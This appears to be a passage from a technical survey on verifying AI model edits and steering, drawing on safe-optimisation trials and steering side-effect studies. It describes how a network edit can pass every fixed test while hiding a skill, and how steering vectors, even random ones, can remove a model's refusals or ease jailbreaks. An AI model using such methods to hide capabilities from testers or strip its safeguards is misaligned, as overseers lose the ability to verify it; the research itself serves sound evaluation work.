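Uddin and colleagues also prove that no finite set of tests can certify that an edit has removed skill A if the tests are chosen by a fixed rule and use only the network's outputs. For any such set, they construct a network and an edit that pass every test even though skill A remains somewhere in the region.

The construction starts from the gaps between test points. Along the first input, choose a gap with centre c and half-width w that contains no test point, and add three neurons that together produce

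tent(x) = β·[ρ(x − c + w) − 2ρ(x − c) + ρ(x − c − w)]

This function is zero up to c − w, rises to a peak of βw at c, and falls back to zero at c + w. It stays at zero beyond that point because the three slopes (β, −2β and β) sum to zero. Suppose we also lower skill A's output by βw/2, half the peak. Once the edit has disabled the neurons that normally produce skill A, the output is −βw/2 at every test point but positive wherever x is within w/2 of c.

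In their demonstration, the skill was absent at all 40,401 points of a 201 × 201 test grid. It survived in a band 0.0006 wide, which the grid missed because the band lay between neighbouring points 0.002 apart. The solver Z3 found an input in the band.

Choosing each test after seeing the earlier results doesn't help if the choice follows a fixed rule. The tent can sit among inputs the rule never selects, so the tester sees the same outputs as from a network without the skill and reaches the same verdict. The operator in the rash example couldn't tell candidates A and B apart for the same reason.

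Random testing does better against a particular tent. The band in the demonstration fills about 0.15% of the region, so 300 random inputs would all miss it 64% of the time, and 3,000 would all miss it only about 1% of the time. If the tent were narrow enough, 3,000 random inputs would probably miss it too. Uddin and colleagues do not prove anything about testers who both pick inputs at random and adapt to earlier answers.

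This doesn't undermine statistical acceptance tests, which put an upper limit on the rate of harm but don't rule it out. If only one input in a million falls in a harmful region, the rate of harm in ordinary traffic can still be very low, but the region becomes a problem when somebody deliberately looks for it.

The tent in the demonstration climbs 0.60 within a distance of 0.0006, a slope of 1,000. An operator who knew that the output couldn't change that fast could also prove removal by testing a fine enough grid of inputs, by the same reasoning that SafeOpt uses between trials. But the two-layer transformer had 448 input dimensions, so a grid with ten values in each would need 10⁴⁴⁸ points.

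The tent is artificial, so Uddin and colleagues also looked for hidden pockets in small networks they had trained in the ordinary way. They found none in 160 networks with two or three inputs, and three in 160 networks with four or five. In each case, the network had passed tests on a full grid and 1,000 random inputs, as well as the checks on skill B, before Z3 found a surviving input. Two million further random inputs hit none of the pockets, so by the 3/n rule each covers less than about 1.5 millionths of all possible inputs. Three cases are too few to show whether such pockets become more common as networks grow.

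### Ablation compared with steering

In the one-layer network, ablation silences the chosen neurons completely, while the simplest kind of steering subtracts a fixed amount s from each neuron's sum. The two edits differ by

steered output − ablated output = Σⱼ aⱼ·ρ(zⱼ(x) − s)

where zⱼ(x) is neuron j's sum before the edit and aⱼ is the weight that connects the neuron to the output. An input that drives a neuron above s still gets through. Once s is at least as large as any sum the neurons can reach, steering and ablation are identical.

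Stronger steering isn't always more effective, though. When some of the neurons raise the output and others lower it, a larger s can bring the skill back. Uddin and colleagues give an example where steering removes the skill for s between 0.5 and 1.5, and again from 2.5 upwards, but not at s = 2. So if two steering coefficients work, an operator can't assume that every value between them does.

They also tested steering with a vector computed as a difference of averages, as the sycophancy vector was. This vector shifts many neurons at once, including some that skill B relies on. In a toy network where the two skills used separate neurons, ablation left B's certified radius unchanged at 0.0996. Steering reduced it to 0.0908 at strength 4 and 0.0656 at strength 16, and stronger steering broke skill B altogether. In the simplified transformer, no steering strength both removed skill A and preserved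 skill B.

However, ablation also harmed B there, reducing its radius from 0.034 to 0.013. Ablation is harmless to B only when the silenced neurons don't contribute to B. Real language models often store concepts in overlapping directions, as Ostermann and colleagues warned, so the clean result from the toy network may not carry over.

Removing a skill can also leave part of its computation intact. In a network with entangled skills, Uddin and colleagues certified that skill A's output never rose above zero after the edit. But changing the input that A depended on could still move that output by as much as 10 units, compared with 63 before the edit.

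Each certified skill, such as checking whether a text contains more opening than closing quotation marks, has an exact definition. Sycophancy has no such definition, and Uddin and colleagues acknowledge that real harmful capabilities do not either. They describe their work as a proof of concept.

### Certifying a region of weights

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) describes how one proof can cover future updates to a model. The method keeps the test questions fixed and lets each weight vary within an interval around its current value. Together the intervals form a box in weight space, and the method looks for a box in which every possible model meets a chosen accuracy floor on those questions. The operator can then train on any data with any method. If a weight leaves its interval, the operator moves it back to the nearest end, and the updated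 model meets the floor without another test.

They check a box with interval arithmetic. If an activation is 2 and a weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1, their product lies between 1.8 and 2.2. Carrying such ranges through the network gives a range for each possible answer's score. A question counts as correct only if the right answer's lowest possible score is higher than every other answer's highest possible score. The share of questions that pass is a lower bound on the accuracy of every model in the box. Computing this bound takes at most four times as much computation as running the network normally.

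A box that contains only the incumbent is safe but useless, so the method searches for a large one by maximising

size of box + λ·(certified accuracy − floor)

The search alternately adjusts the intervals to raise this total and adjusts λ, which grows whenever the certified accuracy is below the floor. Accuracy is hard to optimise because it changes in jumps, so the search uses the probability of the right answer instead, and a final check uses accuracy.

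For a fixed box, each question has a single worst-case result, right or wrong, so the usual correction for sampling applies. With 1,500 holdout questions and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality lowers the certified accuracy by about 3.2 percentage points.

That one correction covers every model in the box, so the operator can try thousands of candidates inside it without dividing the error rate among them. Twenty successive updates inside the box also can't add up to a large loss on the certified task, because the same lower bound on performance applies to each updated model.

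Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues measured how much a network could still learn inside the box, but they don't report how wide the intervals were. In one experiment, a network learned to recognise two handwritten digits and then had to learn two more while its weights stayed inside the box. With the standard method, its accuracy on the new task averaged only 20%. When the researchers used a small sample of the new task to decide which weights needed to change, and froze the other 82.5%, accuracy rose to 73%.

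A box's size was a poor guide to how much useful learning it allowed. The boxes kept growing throughout 1,000 steps of the search, but those that allowed the most appeared early. Later growth seemed to come mostly from weights with little effect on the output. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore save several boxes during the search and select among them during training.

In their language experiments, they certified a single linear layer added to existing language models, including one from OpenAI. The existing models stayed fixed and turned each text into an embedding, which the added layer classified as hate speech or not, or by sentiment. The method certified useful lower bounds on accuracy for the original task while the layer learned new datasets or languages.

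Extending these proofs to deeper networks is difficult because the ranges widen as they pass through the layers. If each layer tripled their width, 30 layers would multiply it by about 200 trillion. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues expect that in deep networks the intervals for early-layer weights would have to be so narrow that those weights could hardly move. Null-space constraints instead restrict the direction of a weight edit. An operator who only steers has to bound only one number, c, but the ranges would still have to pass through every layer after the steered one.

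Like any benchmark test, a certified box could still admit the candidate that gives worse advice about rashes.

### Keeping activations inside a learned region

Nobody can write an exact formula for a toxic or dangerous answer, but a classifier can learn a boundary from examples, and a proof can then refer to that boundary.

Cheng, Baroni and Amo Alonso (2024), in *Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees*, did this with a linear probe, a simple classifier that estimates from an activation x how likely the text is to be toxic. They trained one probe for each layer on 30,000 online comments that people had labelled toxic or not. When the estimate exceeds a chosen limit p, their method adds the shortest vector that brings it back down to p:

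θ = w·(ln(1/p − 1) − w·x) / ‖w‖²

Here w points from the probe's toxic side towards its non-toxic side. The boundary is flat, so one step along w lands exactly on it. An activation already on the allowed side stays unchanged.

After the correction, the probe's estimate is at most p, which follows from algebra. Whether the text is less toxic depends on how good the probe is.

Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, allow curved boundaries. Their method, BarrierSteer, borrows control barrier functions from engineering, where they keep machines such as robots out of dangerous states. A barrier function b(h) is zero or positive when state h is in the safe region and negative outside it. The controller must ensure that

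db/dt ≥ −η·b

where η is a positive number. Deep inside the region, b may fall quickly. The permitted rate shrinks as the boundary approaches and reaches zero at the boundary itself, much as a careful driver slows down on the way to a wall. Outside the region b is negative, so the condition forces it to rise.

Robot engineers can often derive b from the layout of a room, but Tran and colleagues had to learn it. They collected answers from four chat models, used a classifier to label each answer safe or harmful, and gave every activation in an answer that answer's label. This produced about 2.75 million labelled activations per model. They then trained four small networks to act as barriers. A safe activation should get a value of at least zero from all four, and a harmful one should get a negative value from at least one.

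While the model writes, its activation moves by u₀ from one token to the next. If the new activation is outside the learned region, BarrierSteer replaces u₀ with the closest move that meets the condition. For a single barrier, that move is

u = u₀ + ∇b·max(0, −η·b − ∇b·u₀) / ‖∇b‖²

where ∇b is the gradient of b, which points in the direction where b rises fastest. The formula adds just enough of that direction to satisfy the condition. To avoid solving for four barriers at once, BarrierSteer first merges them into one smooth function that is never higher than the lowest of the four. Each correction to Qwen2-1.5B took 2.4 milliseconds.

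Tran and colleagues prove that, under a simplified model of how activations move, an activation inside the merged region stays there. If an activation is outside, its violation shrinks at each step to at most e^(−η) times its previous size. They set η to 0.01 in their main experiments, which guarantees a reduction of only about 1% per step, so halving the violation could take about 69 steps. The theory also assumes that activations move smoothly, whereas real ones jump from token to token. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that a single correction may leave the activation outside the region, and that later layers may produce harmful text even from an activation inside it.

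Experiments are needed to check whether the region matches safe behaviour. The table gives percentages before and after applying BarrierSteer. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. The adaptive tests used prompts optimised against the protected model.

| Model | Harmful answers, standard tests | Harmful answers, adaptive tests | MMLU accuracy | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 → 0.0 | 70 → 53 | 71.9 → 71.9 | 74.2 → 73.7 |
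| Ministral-8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 74 → 20 | 64.7 → 63.1 | 64.2 → 62.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 72 → 2 | 46.5 → 46.6 | 20.9 → 20.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 62 → 25 | 55.7 → 55.7 | 24.9 → 13.0 |

Harmful answers nearly disappeared in the standard tests, but in the adaptive tests the learned region still allowed many of them in three of the four models. For Gemma, the adaptive result also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 23 points.

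Most of the point estimates for accuracy loss would fit a budget of 3 points. The exception is Qwen2-1.5B, which lost nearly half its score on GSM8K. Reducing η to a tenth didn't help. Three other steering methods caused almost the same loss in this model, so the cause may be something they share with BarrierSteer. Raising η to 1 eliminated harmful answers in Qwen's standard tests, but the model then refused 77% of harmless requests, up from 28%, and its MMLU accuracy fell to 37.8%.

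Tran and colleagues tested on harmful requests held out of training, so the barriers didn't simply memorise the examples. But the same classifier labelled the training answers and scored the final ones. If it misclassifies some kind of harmful answer as safe, the barriers learn the same error and the evaluation doesn't detect it.

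## Trials on physical and industrial systems

Researchers designed SafeOpt and related algorithms for machines and patients, so most of the practical experience with them comes from those uses. Its usefulness to the operator of a chat model depends on whether the researchers set their confidence bounds as the proofs require, and on how closely a machine resembles a language model.

### A drone and a car

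In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause tuned a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small aircraft with four rotors. Its controller decided how far to tilt from its position x, its target r and its speed v:

tilt = k₁·(x − r) + k₂·v

The settings to tune were the two gains, k₁ and k₂. In each five-second trial flight, the drone had to move one metre while overhead cameras tracked it. Flights scored worse the further the drone strayed from its target and the harder it had to manoeuvre.

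The drone started with both gains at −0.4, where it flew badly but stably. Lower gains would have made it unstable, and the researchers deliberately included positive gains that were certain to crash it. An ordinary optimiser would have started at gains of 0.1, where uncertainty was highest, and lost control of the drone. SafeOpt kept its first few trials close to the starting gains, then spread out, and finally concentrated on the most promising region. None of its 30 flights scored below the floor. The tuned drone reached its target quickly and smoothly, though the researchers show the improvement only in plots.

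The floor had to be below the starting controller's score, because otherwise no neighbouring setting would have qualified as safe. Likewise, if a steering operator sets a loss budget of zero, the safe set contains only c = 0, so exploring with live users means accepting some possible loss.

Berkenkamp and colleagues set the multiplier b to 2 by hand and dropped the slope limit. They also judged safety by performance, because an unstable drone usually scores badly. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) points out that an aggressive controller can stay close to its target on average and still overshoot or demand more than the motors are allowed to give. It therefore gives each safety requirement its own constraint. Its experiments again use a quadrotor.

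*Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) reports a trial on an autonomous car. Engineers have to retune controllers for each type of vehicle. In this trial, an algorithm called MCLoSBO tuned the controller that steers the car along its planned path, subject to several safety constraints. MCLoSBO extends LoSBO to handle more than one constraint. The paper describes the trial as the first real-world use of an algorithm of this type.

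LoSBO uses only slope limits to determine what is safe, so the trial did not depend on a hand-set multiplier. But a safe drive cannot show that those limits are right for other cars or gains.

### A particle accelerator with a missing sensor

SwissFEL, a free electron laser in Switzerland, accelerates electrons to produce short, bright X-ray pulses for experiments. Its settings drift, so operators have to keep retuning it. In *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces*, Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2019) tuned between 5 and 40 of these settings automatically.

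SafeOpt's grid is impractical with so many settings. The researchers' method, SafeLineBO, draws a straight line through the best setting found so far, runs SafeOpt along that line, and then draws another. On a single line the safe set is an interval, which can grow only at its two ends. But a straight line can run into unsafe settings that a curved route would avoid, so SafeLineBO may fail to reach parts of a U-shaped safe region that SafeOpt could reach by following the curve.

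The constraint required the pulse energy, measured by a gas detector at the end of the beam, to stay above a minimum. SafeLineBO met this constraint in a direct comparison, and the constraint also seemed to speed up the search by ruling out poor settings. After 600 steps, or about 15 minutes, the pulse energy was higher than at the experts' previous setting. The researchers also report one successful run with 40 settings, but they attribute it to the version without safety constraints in a figure caption and to SafeLineBO in the conclusion. They do not report the number of violations or the multiplier they used on the machine.

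SwissFEL also has a limit on how many electrons the beam may lose. Technical problems kept the loss monitors out of use during the trial, so the algorithm enforced only the minimum energy. The new settings could have exceeded the loss limit, and the researchers' data would not have shown it. The operator who can't tell candidates A and B apart has the same problem with every side effect that no benchmark covers.

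### Spinal cord stimulation

Sui and colleagues tried StageOpt on a patient with tetraplegia (paralysis affecting all four limbs) to improve the patient's grip. StageOpt chose which channels of a 32-channel electrode delivered the stimulation. For each pattern of active channels, the researchers exhaustively searched a narrow range of frequencies and strengths. They judged usefulness by comparing patterns, because people often find it easier to say which of two things is better than to score each one.

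Over ten weeks and 564 trials, the algorithm tried no unsafe patterns. The physicians were confident that it had found the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials, and after about 400 its patterns clearly outperformed the best one they had chosen. The paper gives a proven formula for the multiplier but does not state which value the clinic used, or how the researchers turned pain and other bad reactions into a safety score.

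The patient therefore went through several hundred trials before the results clearly beat the physicians' choice. SafeOpt can be wasteful in the same way because it tends to explore the whole safe region, according to *Performance-driven Constrained Optimal Auto-Tuner for MPC* (2025).

*Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) describes a later clinical experiment that relied more on people. Its algorithm, HDSafeBO, started from 132 trials of patterns that therapists commonly use. Of the next 504 trials, the algorithm chose 441 and a therapist chose 63. Therapists supervised every trial, and the researchers allowed only electrode configurations that fitted clinical experience. A good safety record under these conditions would partly reflect the therapists' judgement.

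The aim was to activate one muscle without activating others, and the score for each muscle was

score = response of the target muscle / (1 + total response of the other muscles)

If the target's response is 0.8 and the others' responses add up to 0.6, the score is 0.5. Reducing the others' total to 0.1 raises the score to 0.73. A steering operator could use the same formula, with the drop in sycophancy as the target's response and the changes in other behaviours as the others' responses. But the score leaves out any muscle without a sensor, and it would also leave out any behaviour that nobody measures.

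### Data-centre cooling

A system learning to control a data centre's cooling has to explore while keeping the servers cool. *Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization* (Lu, Zinkevich and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for this, developed at Google and tested in a simulation of one fan coil, which cools air with cold water. The method controls the fan speed and water flow. The simulation tracked five quantities and put an upper limit on one of them, as an operator would for air temperature.

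The method starts from a control setting that experts know to be safe, such as running the fans and water at costly high levels. It assumes that the next state is a linear function of the current state and the controls, plus random noise. It estimates this function from the data so far and calculates how wrong the estimate could be at 95% confidence. It then looks for a ball of settings around the safe one that would stay within the limit for the next 20 steps, or ten minutes, under every plausible version of the function. The ball grows as the estimate improves.

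When the error bound on the estimate exceeded 2.15%, the safe region contained only the original safe setting. After 20,000 measurements, which would take 166 hours on one fan coil, exploring from up to 14 balls at once reduced the bound to about 1.1%, compared with 1.5% for a single ball. The actual errors were only a fifth to a quarter of the bounds, so the safe region was smaller than it had to be.

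Lu and colleagues took the confidence width from theory instead of choosing it by hand, but they did not fully prove the overall procedure safe. The procedure checked only the expected temperature, leaving out random fluctuations, and its search for the worst plausible function could miss the true worst case. They do not report how often the simulated temperature exceeded the limit.

They do show why checking one step ahead isn't enough. In their example, a monitored quantity must stay below 1. An action lowers it from 0.5 to 0.25, which looks like an improvement, but also raises a second quantity that pushes the first to 1.125 at the next step, whatever the controller does. A harmful change to a chat model could pass a short trial for the same reason.

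Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues (2018), in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, applied the approach to a real server floor in a large data centre. After only a few hours of exploration, their system regulated temperature and airflow safely and more efficiently than the existing feedback controllers. Lu and colleagues had expected real exploration to take far less than 166 hours, because experiments in a data centre can run on many fan coils at once and the controller doesn't need an accurate model of conditions that good control avoids.

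The new system also cost less to run than controllers built from data collected without deliberate exploration, according to course slides from the University of Waterloo. This gives some support for deliberately trying a candidate model on a few users instead of relying only on the current model's records.

### Search rankings and simulated clicks

Ranking search results is closer to running a chat model, because the system is software and people react to what it shows them. Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020), in *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, start with the ranking system already in use and train a new one on its recorded clicks. Their algorithm, SEA, switches to the new system only when

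lower bound on the new system ≥ upper bound on the current system

After the switch, the new system shows users different rankings, and their clicks provide data that the old system could never have collected.

The researchers tested SEA on text classification and document retrieval, with simulated user clicks. They report that SEA never did worse than the original system, and that it earned more reward during training than methods that explored freely or not at all. But simulated users don't lose patience or change their habits unless someone programs them to, so the experiments are a much better test of the learning algorithm than of its effect on people.

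SEA uses a proven confidence width, the empirical Bernstein bound, with δ = 5%. One part of that width is

7·M·ln(2/δ) / (3·(t − 1))

where t is the number of searches and M is the largest possible reward divided by the smallest probability of any ranking the current system shows. If the rarest ranking has a 1% chance of appearing and the largest reward is 1, M is 100, and this part alone stays above 0.01 until about 86,000 searches. A chat model's probability of producing any particular 500-token answer is so small that the bound would be useless without some way of grouping answers.

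SEA guarantees at least a 90% probability of not switching to a worse system at any one check, but it checks after every search, so the risk of a bad switch can add up. It also tests the new system on the same clicks it learned from, not on held-out data.

### What one clean run can show

SafeOpt's guarantee covers a whole run, so the drone's 30 flights count as a single observation. In simulations by Fiedler and colleagues with the same multiplier of 2, about 71% of runs had no violation even on the worst curve.

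A researcher would need 59 independent clean runs in a row to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of runs contain a violation. None of these trials comes close to that many independent runs. The 564 spinal trials are good evidence that the algorithm treated that patient safely, but they provide little evidence about how often it would harm a different patient. They also don't test the theorem, because nobody outside the clinic can tell whether the trials used the proven bounds.

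### How a language model differs

The drone had two settings to tune and the accelerator at most 40, whereas a steering vector can contain more than a thousand numbers and a weight edit can change far more. An operator who steers at several layers with fixed vectors could use the idea behind SafeLineBO and change all the steering strengths together, along one line at a time.

Sensors are a bigger difference between these systems and a chat model. A camera or gas detector measures the constrained quantity directly, within seconds. A chat operator can measure benchmark accuracy quickly too, but has no monitor for most of what users care about. SwissFEL was also missing loss monitors, but that fault was temporary.

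Engineers also know roughly where a machine will fail. Berkenkamp and colleagues knew before the first flight which gains would crash the drone, and they expected performance to vary fairly smoothly across the rest. Nobody can derive from first principles the coefficient at which an AI model will start giving bad medical advice, and testing a copy reveals only the harms that appear offline.

Returning to a safe setting also undoes less of the harm in a deployed model than in a physical system. Turning up the fans and water usually cools a server floor that has become too warm. Setting c back to zero restores the incumbent immediately, but it doesn't help a user who has already followed bad advice. Users also remember earlier conversations and may trust the model less because of them, whereas the drone could start each flight afresh.

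The precautions in the later spinal experiment are easier to transfer to a chat model than the algorithms' guarantees, because they don't require a slope limit or a kernel. A chat operator could start with coefficients that caused no problems offline, rule out any that lowered benchmark scores, and give clinicians the authority to stop the trial as they read its medical conversations.

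## Experiments on language models: how far steering and edits spill over

Engineers could name in advance most of the ways a drone might fail, but researchers working with language models first had to find out how many other behaviours change when they steer one behaviour, and by how much.

Ong and colleagues built a steering vector for each of their 67 behaviours from about 50 pairs of prompts, one prompt expressing the behaviour and the other suppressing it. They kept a vector only if it reliably changed its target behaviour. That left 52 vectors for each of two Gemma-3 models (4 and 12 billion parameters) and 47 for Qwen2.5-7B.

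For each vector they found the widest range of coefficients at which the model still wrote coherent text. They then tried five evenly spaced strengths within that range on 96 prompts, with four answers per prompt at each strength. Another model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, in most cases from 1 to 4. For each prompt and behaviour, they fitted a straight line to the 20 scores:

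slope = Σ (c − c̄)·(s − s̄) / Σ (c − c̄)²

Here s is the score, c is the steering coefficient, and the bars mark averages. Multiplying the average slope over the 96 prompts by the width of the coefficient's range gives the change in the behaviour from one end of the range to the other. If the coefficient can run from −0.02 to 0.02 and the average slope is 10, the behaviour changes by 0.4 points.

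On each Gemma model this gave 3,432 pairs of a steered behaviour and some other behaviour. Testing every pair at the 5% level would produce about 170 false findings even if steering had no side effects at all. Ong and colleagues therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

pₖ ≤ 0.05·k / 3,432

It then accepts the first k pairs as real, which keeps the expected share of false findings among them to about 5%. On the smaller Gemma, 1,124 pairs passed, so perhaps 56 of them are false. The Bonferroni correction is stricter, because it limits the chance of even one false finding.

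Between 33% and 50% of pairs passed the test, depending on the model. The strongest side effect on the smaller Gemma came from steering it to explain its policies more clearly, which raised its initiative (how often it volunteers suggestions) by 1.09 points. Steering initiative changed 36 other behaviours, compared with 9 for steering the detection of harmful intent. Ong and colleagues treat the pairs that failed the test as having no effect, but the test would typically miss a change smaller than about 0.1 points.

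One pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in side effects in all three models. It runs from terse answers to elaborate ones with more examples, explanation and unrequested advice. An operator could catch much of the spillover just by tracking how much the model elaborates. On the Gemma models, however, the pattern accounts for only 41 to 43% of the squared effects on four core safety behaviours, compared with roughly 70% for all behaviours.

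The same data offer some evidence that language models respond smoothly to steering, as SafeOpt assumes. A standard test rejected a straight-line response for 12 to 23% of prompts, compared with the 5% or so expected if every response were a straight line, and allowing for a curve improved the fit only a little. But Ong and colleagues had already excluded the coefficients that produced incoherent text, and testing only five strengths can easily miss a sudden drop between two of them.

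The judge's reliability is less clear. A second judge from another model family ranked the answers almost identically (a correlation of 0.93). But when one of the researchers rated 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, the correlation between their scores and the judge's ranged from 0.30 to 1.00 and reached the preset target of 0.70 on only four behaviours. A person might disagree with the judge on many of the other eleven.

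### Forecasting a side effect without steering

Measuring all these effects took about 128,000 steered answers per model. Comparing the steering vectors themselves needs less compute. Their cosine similarity is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Two vectors that point roughly the same way might have similar effects.

Similarity is a poor guide to side effects because the similarity of A to B equals that of B to A, so it has to predict the same effect in both directions. On the smaller Gemma, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Where both effects in a pair were significant, they had opposite signs in 18 to 26% of cases. Similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects for behaviours left out of the fit. The best of several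 adjusted versions reached 23%, but which version was best differed between models.

Ong and colleagues' own forecast treats the steered behaviour and the affected behaviour differently. It needs only ordinary, unsteered answers, between 1,288 and 2,039 per model. From these they first train a linear probe r for each behaviour, which estimates the judge's score from the activations at a later layer. They also fit a matrix W that predicts the activations at that later layer from those at the layer where steering takes place. If v is the steering vector, the forecast is

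predicted effect = (W·v) · r

W·v estimates what the added vector becomes by the later layer. Multiplying the result by r estimates whether the added vector raises or lowers the behaviour's score.

An invented two-dimensional example shows why the extra step matters. Let v = (1, 0) and r = (0.5, 2). Their dot product is 0.5, so the behaviour should increase. Suppose the layers in between turn v into (0.8, −0.3). The dot product with r is then 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the behaviour should decrease.

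To test the method, Ong and colleagues withheld each behaviour in turn and predicted its side effects. They used only behaviours that the probes could recognise reliably, between 37 and 46 per model. Among the 10% of pairs with the largest predicted effects, the predicted sign was right 68% of the time on the smaller Gemma, 78% on the larger one and 71% on Qwen. Always guessing the more common sign would have been right 50 to 58% of the time.

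That result looks less impressive beside plain cosine similarity, which had the right sign for 66, 75 and 67% of the pairs it flagged. The differences between the two methods are too small to distinguish from chance. However, the new method ranked side effects better overall, and its advantage was statistically significant in five of six comparisons. It also works for behaviours that have no usable steering vector, for which cosine similarity can't be calculated.

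An operator who tested only the flagged tenth of pairs would miss most of the largest side effects, because that tenth contained 18 to 23% of them. Flagging half of all pairs raised this to 62 to 69%. Knowing which behaviours move easily whatever one steers helped more in finding large effects than the forecast did. Of the five behaviours with the highest average sensitivity, 42 to 54% were among the most affected, compared with 25 to 34% of the five that the forecast ranked highest. But someone has to measure those averages on the same model first. The forecast is most useful for deciding what to test early, and it doesn't estimate a loss that the operator could compare with a budget.

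### Which side effects do harm

A change in initiative may be welcome or irritating, so counting side effects doesn't tell an operator how much damage steering does. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) used tests on which most changes are clearly for better or worse. They applied five steering methods to Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, aiming to reduce hallucination, reduce bias, or remove the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. They included the last goal to see how easily someone could break a model's safeguards and what else would change.

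They then measured what happened on the datasets outside the target. Their summary measure, entanglement, is

entanglement = √[(1/N) Σ (y′ − y)²]

where y and y′ are the scores on one dataset before and after steering, and N is the number of datasets. Squaring stops gains from cancelling losses. If one score rises by 3 points, another falls by 3 and a third stays the same, the average change is zero but the entanglement is about 2.4 points.

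Entanglement counts improvements as side effects too, so Siu and colleagues split the squared changes into harmful and beneficial ones. They left out political views, where neither direction is better. Harmful changes made up 84.3% of the squared total but only 515 of the 990 cases, with 343 improvements and 132 cases of no change. The largest changes were therefore mostly harmful.

The 84.3% depends heavily on removing refusal, an intervention that an ordinary operator would never choose. If we add up the squared values that Siu and colleagues publish for each target, removing refusal accounts for about 72% of the total. Harmful changes still make up roughly 79% of the rest, so the pattern also holds for steering with a benign purpose, though the side effects there were much smaller.

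Some of those smaller effects may be noise. The tests of social behaviours, such as sycophancy or encouraging users to keep chatting, had about 110 prompts each. If steering flipped 10% of the answers with no tendency in either direction, a typical score would move by about 3 points. The measured entanglement on social behaviours was 3.7 points for bias steering and 4.2 for hallucination steering. However, noise should improve scores about as often as it worsens them, so it can't explain why the effects were mostly harmful.

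The operator in the running example would have missed most of these changes, because scores on a benchmark of science questions can barely change while the model becomes more sycophantic. Reasoning scores, which include ARC-Challenge, moved by only about 1 point whichever target Siu and colleagues steered. When they removed refusal, social behaviours moved by 12.9 points, nearly all for the worse.

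Chat models sometimes refuse harmless requests. Xiong and colleagues (2026) found in *Steering Externalities*, which Ong and colleagues cite, that steering a model to comply with such requests can also make it easier to jailbreak, meaning easier to talk into answering harmful ones. Benchmarks such as MMLU contain no harmful requests, so detecting this loss requires a protected measure based on prompts that try to get around the model's safeguards.

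Side effects also differ between models in ways that are hard to predict. Steering against hallucination shifted Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Siu and colleagues also steered Llama towards better moral judgements, and two of the methods made it more biased. An operator therefore can't rely on a test of the same method on another model.

Siu and colleagues tried two ways of limiting the spillover. Their standard procedure discarded any setting whose next-token predictions on ordinary instructions had an average KL divergence of more than 0.1 from the unsteered model's. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled for refusal and hallucination steering. The filter still leaves room for side effects. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of 0.1 allows the probability of any outcome to shift by up to 22 percentage points at a single token, and the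 limit doesn't cover other kinds of prompt.

The other approach steers only when a prompt's activations resemble those of the prompts that need it. For refusal, this kept nearly all the effect of unfiltered steering and caused about as little entanglement as filtered steering. It worked less well for bias, because the bias prompts were so similar to ordinary ones that the steering switched on too often. Even with this condition, steering Llama against one kind of hallucination left it partly jailbroken, more biased and worse at moral judgements.

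The models wrote at most 64 tokens per answer, so these measurements would miss side effects that appear later in a long reply. GPT-4o judged the social behaviours, and its agreement with human raters on that benchmark is only moderate to good (Cohen's kappa averages 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement). Siu and colleagues treat those results as trends.

### Random directions and refusal

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Rogue Scalpel* that a steering vector can weaken refusal even when its direction is chosen at random. They gave models 100 harmful requests from a standard benchmark while adding random vectors. Averaged over 1,000 directions, Llama3-8B complied with 17% of the requests and Qwen2.5-7B with 10%.

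Ong and colleagues also tested random directions as a check on their measurements. Even at 7.5 times the usual coefficient, these moved judged scores by only about 0.007 points on the four-point scale. Taken at face value, this result conflicts with the other experiment, in which random vectors were dangerous.

The strength of the steering probably explains much of the difference. Both groups express the length of the added vector as a multiple of the typical length of the model's activations, so their coefficients are roughly comparable:

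| Experiment | Model | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Ong and colleagues, largest coherent setting for each behaviour | Gemma-3-4B | 0.008 to 0.06 |
| Same | Gemma-3-12B | 0.02 to 0.1 |
| Same | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| Korznikov and colleagues, all 100 requests | Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5 |
| Same | Llama3-8B | 2.0 |

At a coefficient of 2.0, the random vector is twice as long as the activation it is added to. If Ong and colleagues ran their check on a Gemma model, 7.5 times the usual coefficient would be at most 0.75, the weakest setting Korznikov and colleagues tried. On Qwen2.5-7B, the only model in both studies, the harmful-request experiment used about two to five times the strength that Ong and colleagues considered compatible with coherent text.

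The two groups also measured different things. Ong and colleagues' borderline prompts mix harmless requests with ones that have both good and bad uses, so a change in refusal there may not be a safety failure. They acknowledge that their prompts don't test resistance to jailbreaks. Averaging scores over many answers can also hide a few bad ones, but this can't be the whole explanation, because if 10% of answers went from full refusal to full compliance, the average would move by about 0.3 points, more than 40 times the change they observed.

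Their check was also very small, covering six cells of the results table with one random seed. Korznikov and colleagues tested a single harmful request and found that Llama3-8B complied under 8% of random directions at the most effective strength. At that rate, someone who tried six directions would see no compliance 61% of the time. Testing the same 1,000 directions on Qwen2.5-7B, at both strengths and with both measures, would show which explanation matters most.

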